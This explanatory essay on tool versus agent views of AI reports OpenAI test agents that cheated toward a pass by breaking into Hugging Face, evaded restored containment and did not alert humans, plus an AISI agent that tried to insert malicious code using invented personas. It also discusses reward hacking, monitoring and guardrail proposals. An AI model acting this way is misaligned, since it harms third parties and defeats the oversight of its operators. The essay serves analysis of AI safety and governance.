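Within hours, the agents could produce the correct secret for any exercise, and submitting it would have earned a pass. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the secret. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected. As part of that effort, they attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find records that would show how the scorer worked.

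On July 10, one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face that were exposed on the internet. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to make the company's servers disclose private data, and hundreds of others joined in. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours took part. The agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

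METR had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The scorer was the main motive for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions, which differs less from METR's results than it appears to, since most agents had both motives. METR also didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

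The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, so they had not misunderstood its scope, as an aligned delegate might. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another explained why it would continue: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

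### Warnings and discovery

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks:

- **Late May.** An internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **June 27.** A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym. The people on call advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
- **July 4 to 7.** The agents' heavy use knocked out the shared store, and investigators found that someone had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the routes it had found, and restarted the tests.

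According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) calls this a failure to act on several warnings.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19, OpenAI looked more closely after an alert about separate activity inside its network. A day later, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI stopped the tests, informed Hugging Face, and publicly disclosed its part on July 21. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model.

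### Faulty containment or unrequested aims

Under the tool paradigm, the intrusion was an industrial accident: a machine caused harm without intending to, and investigators should ask who removed the safeguards. OpenAI switched off the filters, set impossible exercises, connected supposedly isolated agents to a shared service and let the tests continue after an alarm. People made each of those choices, and a different choice at several points would probably have prevented the intrusion. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

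On the agent reading, this account is correct but incomplete. It describes the missing safeguards but doesn't explain why software that was supposed to attack a test program attacked Hugging Face instead. To explain that, an investigator has to mention that the agents were trying to get a passing score and had a mistaken assumption about how OpenAI awarded it. This explanation doesn't require the agents to have had malice, consciousness or any goal that outlasted the exercise.

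| | Tool reading | Agent reading |
|---|---|---|
| What should happen when OpenAI closes one gap | The problem stops unless another part fails | The agents look for another gap |
| Where trouble should start | Wherever a barrier is weak | Mostly where the permitted route to a pass is blocked |
| Main remedies | Stronger barriers, automatic limits, a reliable way to stop the system | Solvable tasks, better scoring, different training, monitoring of the agents' reasoning |

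The events of early July favour the agent reading on the first prediction. OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7 with the known routes closed, and by the next day agents had found a different way to exchange messages and were reaching the internet again. A defender of the tool reading can correctly reply that the rebuilt store was still faulty, but a tool doesn't search for a way around new restrictions, as these agents did.

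The exercises agents were given also affected whether they joined the message board. The 198 unsolved exercises made up 22% of the set but 93% of those discussed on the board. If weak barriers were the whole explanation, agents with solvable exercises should have joined about as often. Agents were also more likely to join when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

Training had taught the research model some of this behaviour. In one training exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no control for setting it. The agent gained wider access to the machine, used it to change the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the model's training runs. The example directly challenges the tool paradigm, in which an interface's functions define what can happen, because the agent got around the missing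 function.

The scoring may have encouraged cheating too. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined the July test. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of an October article in Fortune, they found that an agent received the same failing grade whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. Suppose a pass is worth 1 point, admitting defeat is worth 0, and getting caught costs c points. If cheating works with probability p, its average value is:

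p − c × (1 − p)

Without a penalty, cheating that has a 5% chance of success is worth 0.05 points, more than admitting defeat. With a penalty of 0.1, the value falls to −0.045. A small penalty could therefore discourage cheating that is unlikely to succeed, though it would also make avoiding detection more valuable.

Instructions also had a large effect. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software that its customers get, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary tests. This is encouraging, but barriers are still needed. If one agent in ten had misbehaved before, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about 20 misbehaving agents in a batch of 20,000.

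OpenAI's explanation has moved towards the agent reading. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the intrusion mainly as a security issue and later concluded that models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". OpenAI's remedies reflect both readings. It is adding independent layers of isolation, but also changing its training and using software to monitor the agents' written reasoning. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though this monitoring depends on agents continuing to write down what they are trying to do.

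### A test with the internet switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a related incident two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI detected unusual traffic on July 28, stopped the runs within an hour, and found no evidence of real-world harm.

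AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so nothing escaped from a sandbox here. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters and hadn't specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

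The difference between models suggests that an open connection doesn't by itself produce such behaviour. That difference could still fit the tool reading, since one brand of saw can be more dangerous than another. The numbers are also small, and most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. Impossible exercises explain only part of the behaviour. Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, but in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still went outside the task.

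AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agents believed the people they contacted were real. If an agent thought it was in a simulation, its aim would have been less troubling, but the maintainer would have received the same messages. A restricted connection would prevent that kind of mistake, which better training might not.

Misbehaviour was uncommon overall in both incidents. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 that joined the attack were no more than a few percent. But nearly all agents took part once they had spent time on the message board. An average over separate runs therefore poorly predicts what agents will do when they can influence one another.

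### Who is responsible

The agent view seems to describe the intrusion better than the tool view does, but that doesn't make the agents responsible for it. They have no money to pay damages, and a court can't usefully punish them. The tool view can still be right about responsibility even where it describes the system incompletely.

A Canadian case shows how this works with a simpler system. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline didn't give this reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

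In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, finding that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for the information it provided. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

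The decision doesn't bind other courts, and breaking into another company is much further from a test exercise than giving wrong fare information is from a chatbot's normal job. Comparing an AI agent with an employee could help the agent's owner, because employers are generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work but can sometimes escape liability when an employee does something unrelated to it. The owner of a dangerous machine can't use that defense. The tool view may therefore protect victims of unrequested actions better than the agent view does.

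California is relying on much the same idea. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that he argues the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough oversight. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, the loss of control would strengthen the case against OpenAI, because the company was responsible for preventing it.

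The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive extends product rules to software more directly by treating software, including AI systems, as a product. As adopted, it applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must also consider its ability to keep learning after release.

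The directive would have helped neither Moffatt nor Hugging Face. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted private data, so it excludes Moffatt's overpriced ticket and Hugging Face's losses as a company. It also applies to products on the market, while OpenAI's research model was for internal use. Constantin (2026) notes more generally in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover that model.

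### Who may stop an agent

Liability rules mostly apply after someone is harmed. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that the law also needs new rules on who may interrupt AI agents, when, and on what evidence. Anyone can stop an escalator by pressing the red button beside it, and the danger is usually obvious. A group of AI agents is harder to stop because control is divided among several companies, stopping one part may leave the rest running, and the system may find a way around the attempt.

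Perez examined 40 legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could resume. He also had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody had stopped the system. Judging whether someone could have stopped it takes a lot of guesswork, so the survey of laws is probably stronger evidence.

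He proposes requiring companies to maintain a way to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it. Authorities would get emergency powers over the computing infrastructure, and supervisors and independent evaluators would get access to the evidence they need. There would also have to be a fallback in case a stop failed.

The intrusion supports his argument. On June 27, OpenAI's staff knew which test was causing the alert and could have stopped the test, but decided they didn't need to. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems but had no control over OpenAI's. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint alleges that another agent left its sandbox on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run allegedly continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

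Perez's proposals would place duties on companies and officials, as the law already does for railways and chemical plants. None of them requires the law to treat an agent as a person. OpenAI has already adopted a similar measure for itself, and now expects its staff to pause the activity that set off a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Perez wants duties of this kind to be binding on every company that runs such agents.

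## Proposals to keep advanced AI in the form of tools

Some researchers argue that people could get most of what they want from very capable AI without giving one general system goals and the freedom to act on its own. Eric Drexler would divide the work among many limited services. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues would build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI is an ordinary technology and that people should keep it that way. All of these proposals face Gwern's objection that agents will outdo tools at learning and reasoning as well as at acting.

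### Many services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Each service performs a bounded task with limited time and computing power, and then stops.

Translation is his main example. A translator does better work if it knows some history, psychology and chemistry, but its task is only to turn one text into another. Training that rewards both quality and efficiency would lead it to use that knowledge only for translating. A system can therefore know a great deal about the world without having plans to change it.

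The services can cover a wide range of tasks because some of them develop new services. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, Drexler argues that AI research and development is itself a set of tasks, and that AI will automate more and more of these along with other tasks. Eventually, anyone with a new task could have a service built for it, so the collection of services could do what a general agent could. He calls this "comprehensive AI services" and describes his framework as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".

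Drexler tries the idea out on cancer research. Nate Soares of MIRI had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources, cover the planet with laboratories or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give a single system that task. For one type of tumour, the work might be divided like this:

| Task | What the service receives | What it returns | Who decides what happens next |
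|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target | Tumour samples and published research | Proteins the tumour may depend on, with the evidence for each | Researchers |
| Design a drug | One protein, and limits on toxicity and cost | Candidate molecules with simulated results | Researchers, after a rival service has looked for faults |
| Run laboratory tests | A protocol and a fixed budget | Measurements | Researchers |
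| Plan a trial | The measurements and the rules on human trials | Several plans with their costs, benefits and risks | The hospital and the regulator |
| Build a missing service | A request for a way to predict heart damage | A new prediction model and its test results | Engineers |

No service in the table has the job of curing cancer, so none would get a better result by kidnapping a patient. Drexler also expects training to discourage side activities, because they waste time and computing power. People stay involved because judging benefits and risks is part of the work, and the law also requires their involvement in experiments on patients.

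He accepts that the need for speed will exclude people from some decisions, such as guiding missiles and trading shares. But choosing which drug to develop takes months. If an AI system can make an excellent choice, it can also offer an excellent set of options, and reading them takes very little of that time.

Most services in the table would fit the tool paradigm, but the one that runs laboratory tests would not, because it carries out a long series of actions itself. Drexler explicitly counts such task-focused agents among his services, so his proposal is closer to supervised delegation. He acknowledges that comprehensive services would make it easy to build the dangerous general agents he wants to avoid, but he expects equally capable advisory and security services to restrain those agents.

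### Ngo's objections and the models that followed

Richard Ngo, who later co-wrote the chapter on the tool paradigm, talked with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he described a trade-off in which powerful services are hard to make safe and weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo gave the blog post he was writing as one example of work that is hard to divide. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and it changed as he wrote, so he couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the post. Even when work divides neatly, people use the same mental faculties for nearly all of it. Ngo thought it would be more efficient to build those faculties once, in a system that could pick up new tasks quickly.

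Ngo also worried about whatever coordinates the services. In the cancer project, someone has to notice that a drug failed because the protein was the wrong target, and send the work back to the beginning. A service that did this for large projects would need to understand the world broadly and follow plans for months, which would make it a lot like a general agent. Ngo guessed that Drexler would split the coordinator into services too. They would then disagree about whether the split version could compete.

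Ngo has turned out to be right about efficiency. A single language model now translates, summarises, writes programs and answers medical questions, and nobody had to build a separate system for each task. But developers often give copies of the same model separate roles, much as Drexler wanted. Sumner did this with Claude in the Bun project.

Drexler sees recent practice as support for his view. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he envisions competing models proposing plans, people choosing among those plans with AI advice, and specialised systems carrying out tasks within set budgets. He thinks people expect AI to have a drive to survive only because every intelligence they have known came from evolution. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his writing, describes this rejection of anthropomorphism as central to his thinking.

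Drexler also claims that bounded tasks don't lead a system to seek power or resources, and that giving systems rival roles prevents them from colluding. The Hugging Face intrusion counts against the first claim, because bounding the agents' task didn't restrict the methods they used. Each agent had one exercise with a clear end, yet hundreds of them broke into another company's computers to pass it.

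Drexler's claim about collusion holds up better, because OpenAI's test met almost none of his conditions. Nearly all the agents ran on one model, which OpenAI had trained to collaborate, and they all had the same kind of job. Drexler would use different models in opposed roles and restrict communication between them. But restricting communication may be the hardest part, since OpenAI had also meant to keep its agents apart.

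### A scientist without goals

Bengio, a computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, would remove a system's goals instead of limiting them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger to the two main ways of training AI. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for its results, and a capable enough system may learn that it can seize the source of the reward, as a grown bear can take the fish from its trainer's hand. The other method trains a system to imitate human text. Because people have goals and sometimes deceive each other, a system that imitates them may do the same.

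The proposed alternative, "Scientist AI", has two parts. A world model produces theories that might explain the data, written as statements about causes and effects, and gives each theory a probability. An inference machine uses these theories to answer questions and gives each answer a probability.

Suppose fish are dying in a river that runs past a factory. The world model contains two theories, a chemical leak and a lack of oxygen in hot weather. Leaks are rarer than hot weather, so the theories start with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The model then receives evidence that fish have died only downstream of the factory, which is much more likely if there was a leak. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that theory, then scales the products so they add up to 1.

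| Theory | Starting probability | Probability of the evidence | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical leak | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Lack of oxygen | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

Someone now asks whether the deaths would stop if the factory stopped releasing waste. Say the probability is 0.95 if there is a leak and 0.05 if the problem is oxygen. The inference machine averages over both theories:

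0.69 × 0.95 + 0.31 × 0.05 = 0.67

A system that simply adopted the more likely theory would answer 0.95, which is far too confident.

Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to distinguish what people write from what is true, which training a model only to predict text does not particularly encourage. If a factory's owner writes that its waste is harmless, the system should treat this only as evidence that the owner wrote it. The waste may be harmless, or the owner may have an interest in saying so.

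The Scientist AI proposal is based on the view that an AI system risks escaping human control only if it has intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. The Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but could act only by giving probabilities. Its training would favour a single correct probability for each question, so it would have no room to choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Karnofsky's tool mode, by comparison, still searched for the action with the highest score.

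Even a bare probability can affect events. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may rush to withdraw their money and make it fail, whereas if it predicts that the bank is safe, they may leave their money there and the bank survives. Either prediction would be correct once people had read it, so the system's answer would in effect determine the outcome. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence. Its answer would then no longer depend on how people react to it, but it would describe a slightly different world from the one in which the customers read it.

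### Using the scientist to check an agent

Bengio and colleagues think companies may build powerful agents anyway, so they would also use the Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that each action an agent proposed would cause harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. With a limit of 1%, an estimate of 0.6% would normally let the action through. But if the true probability could be as high as 2%, a cautious guardrail would block the action.

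Such a guardrail could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face if it had recognised the agents' commands as harmful. Recognising harmful commands is difficult, and Claude Code's classifier, which does a similar job, misses some dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by running a program that carries out its answers. Tallinn had given the same warning about Karnofsky's tool mode. They propose having another copy screen the questions and answers and block any that are too risky. But that protects people only as long as the operator leaves the screening on, and OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters for the July test. Bengio's team acknowledges that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international treaties.

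A more basic problem is that the right theory may be missing. If a parasite is killing the fish and the world model never generates that theory, the answer of 0.67 has no sound basis, and a margin of error calculated from the other two theories won't reveal the mistake. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. They would start the system with every existing scientific theory, so that it at least wouldn't overlook an explanation people already had. Human scientists can't promise much more than this, but a guardrail has to deal with agents that may find methods nobody has thought of.

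Much of the design was still a plan in early 2026. Bengio and colleagues would first fine-tune an existing language model to propose explanations and use it as a guardrail. In the long term, they want to train the system from scratch, which would give stronger assurances of safety. Bengio founded a nonprofit organisation, LawZero, in 2025 to pursue this work.

Some of the components already exist. Generative flow networks, a method from 2021, learn to produce candidates in proportion to their scores. In the river example, such a network would propose the leak about 69% of the time and the lack of oxygen about 31% of the time, whereas a method that searches only for the best theory would always propose the leak. By 2024, researchers had used the technique to fine-tune how language models generate chains of reasoning.

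Outside assessments have been cautious. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from the standard way of training leading models. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that would prove its designs safe and have non-AI methods check the proofs, but makes this conditional on the Scientist AI being technically feasible. Tests of the sampling method are encouraging, but they don't show that a complete Scientist AI would work or that it could keep up with an agent.

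### Gwern's learning argument

Gwern thinks it could not. His economic argument was that people prefer systems that act for them. His second argument is that agents are also better at working things out, because learning and reasoning involve constant choices, and a system can learn to make those choices better than a fixed procedure does. He finds such choices at several levels:

| Level | What the system chooses | Example |
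|---|---|---|
| Computation | Which part of the input to examine, and for how long | It spends more time on the blurred part of a photograph |
| Training | Which examples to learn from, and how much to adjust after each | It goes back to the examples it got wrong |
| Data | Which new examples to request | It has 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat, so it asks for cats |
| Design | The size and structure of the network | It tries many designs and keeps the best |
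| Outside world | Which actions or experiments to try | A robot arm attempts to grip an object and improves on its best attempt |

Choosing tests well can save a lot of work. Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature at which a material starts to crack, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. A test at 500 degrees shows which half of the range contains the answer. Another in the middle of that half narrows it to a quarter, and ten tests narrow it to about one degree. Picking temperatures at random would take roughly 2,000 tests to get as close.

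Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to do nothing except communicate. If acting doesn't help with a problem, the agent does just that and performs as well as the tool. If acting does help, the agent can do better. In terms of sets, every way that a tool can behave is also open to an agent, so:

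best result open to an agent ≥ best result open to a tool

He states two assumptions. The agent must have enough data to learn when it should stop acting, and it must look far enough ahead for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the drawbacks. He also points out that the proof allows for a tie, so someone could accept it and still believe that tools and agents are equally intelligent.

The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but developers have to find a good system on a limited budget, and having more options can make that search harder. Gwern accepts that agents are harder to build, may need much more computing power to train, and sometimes need more data. He still expects agents to win out over tools as computers improve and tasks become harder.

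The meaning of "best" also matters. If developers measure only the score on a task, additional options appear to have no downside. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had every option that a properly isolated agent would have had, plus a way onto the internet, which they used to attack another company. By Gwern's measure, the best result available to them was still no worse than an isolated agent's.

### Choices that stay inside the computer

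Most of the choices on Gwern's list needn't affect anything outside the computer. Tesseract, for example, spends extra computation on a badly matched blob, but it still fits the tool paradigm because the user gets a single transcription to check. Gwern's evidence therefore shows that tools improve when they can direct their own computation, but not that they have to act on the world.

Gwern and Drexler cite some of the same research, in which reinforcement learning searches for better neural network designs. Gwern sees it as part of a trend towards agents at every level, while Drexler sees it as an example of a service that automates one part of AI development. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is similarly ambiguous. It first learned to predict people's moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Gwern uses this to show the value of acting in an environment, although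 the games took place inside a computer.

The Scientist AI would have many of the same advantages. During training, it would adjust only its own internal parameters, using a fixed dataset, and would gain nothing by changing the world. Bengio and colleagues also think its probabilities can guide the choice of experiments. For example, it could recommend the measurement that would best distinguish a leak from a lack of oxygen, perhaps the oxygen level upstream.

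A person or another machine would still have to take the measurement, which gives Gwern's argument some force. Waiting a day for a water sample hardly matters, but an agent that runs its own experiments could get much further ahead in a field where each experiment takes a second and the next one depends on the result.

A system's choices can still be harmful when they stay inside a computer. OpenAI's research model learned to probe for wider access during training exercises, and training had rewarded it for doing so. Gwern warns that a sufficiently intelligent tool may find dangerous strategies during its internal planning. Bengio and colleagues argue that their system differs from an agent trained in a simulation because it has no explicit reward, considers several theories at once and keeps no memory between questions of its interactions with the world. But they accept that some of the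 danger could return if people asked it for plans of action.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, focus less on designing a new kind of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society and remained under human control. They use "normal technology" to describe present AI, predict its future and recommend how to treat it, and someone can accept one of these views without the others.

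As a description, it means that today's AI is a tool people can control. This is accurate for most everyday uses, including the tenant's letter to her landlord. It doesn't fit OpenAI's July test very well, since the agents spent days doing things nobody at the company had asked for, mostly without anyone there knowing.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into useful products, and other organisations have to rearrange their work around those products. Factories took around 40 years to do this with electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect safety concerns to slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, and supervising AI to make up more and more of human work. The Hugging Face intrusion is weak evidence for or against their prediction of slow economic change, because a system can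 escape control in a laboratory long before most businesses have found a use for it.

They recommend controlling AI with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and giving each system access only to what it needs. They also want governments to make society better at withstanding failures rather than try to restrict powerful AI to a few companies. The intrusion supports their case for the familiar controls, because tighter access and an earlier shutdown would probably have prevented it, whatever the agents were trying to do.

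Gwern would object that competition will reward companies for removing these controls. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that careless companies often lose. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo continued while Uber and Cruise gave up their programmes after serious accidents. Knight Capital's losses also partly support their view. Its near-collapse gave other trading firms a good reason to install automatic limits, but not to go back to approving every order by hand.

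They have since clarified the limits of their view. In November 2025, they published a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. Both sides agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that aligning AI with human intentions is an unsolved problem, and that AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems, which implies that people have to work to keep AI a tool.

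### Campaigns for "tool AI"

Physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark lead the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. They want governments to help keep such AI in the form of tools. Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre takes AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence" and sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would limit the computing power that developers may use and make them strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three.

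Aguirre's definition permits more than the tool paradigm does. It would allow Waymo cars, which aren't general, and text-only chat assistants, which have little autonomy. Coding agents come much closer to combining all three properties, and somebody would have to decide how much of each to allow.

Tegmark's definition is simpler but harder to apply in advance, because people may not know whether they can control a system until they lose control of it. In early July 2026, OpenAI believed it had confined its agents to a sandbox.

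Any law based on autonomy also has to cover more than the model. If regulators approved a model as a tool before its release, they would miss later changes, such as Claude Code's new default setting or a customer's program that acts on a chat model's replies. They would also need rules for the businesses and individuals who connect models to email accounts, payment systems and other software, and who far outnumber the companies training the most capable models.
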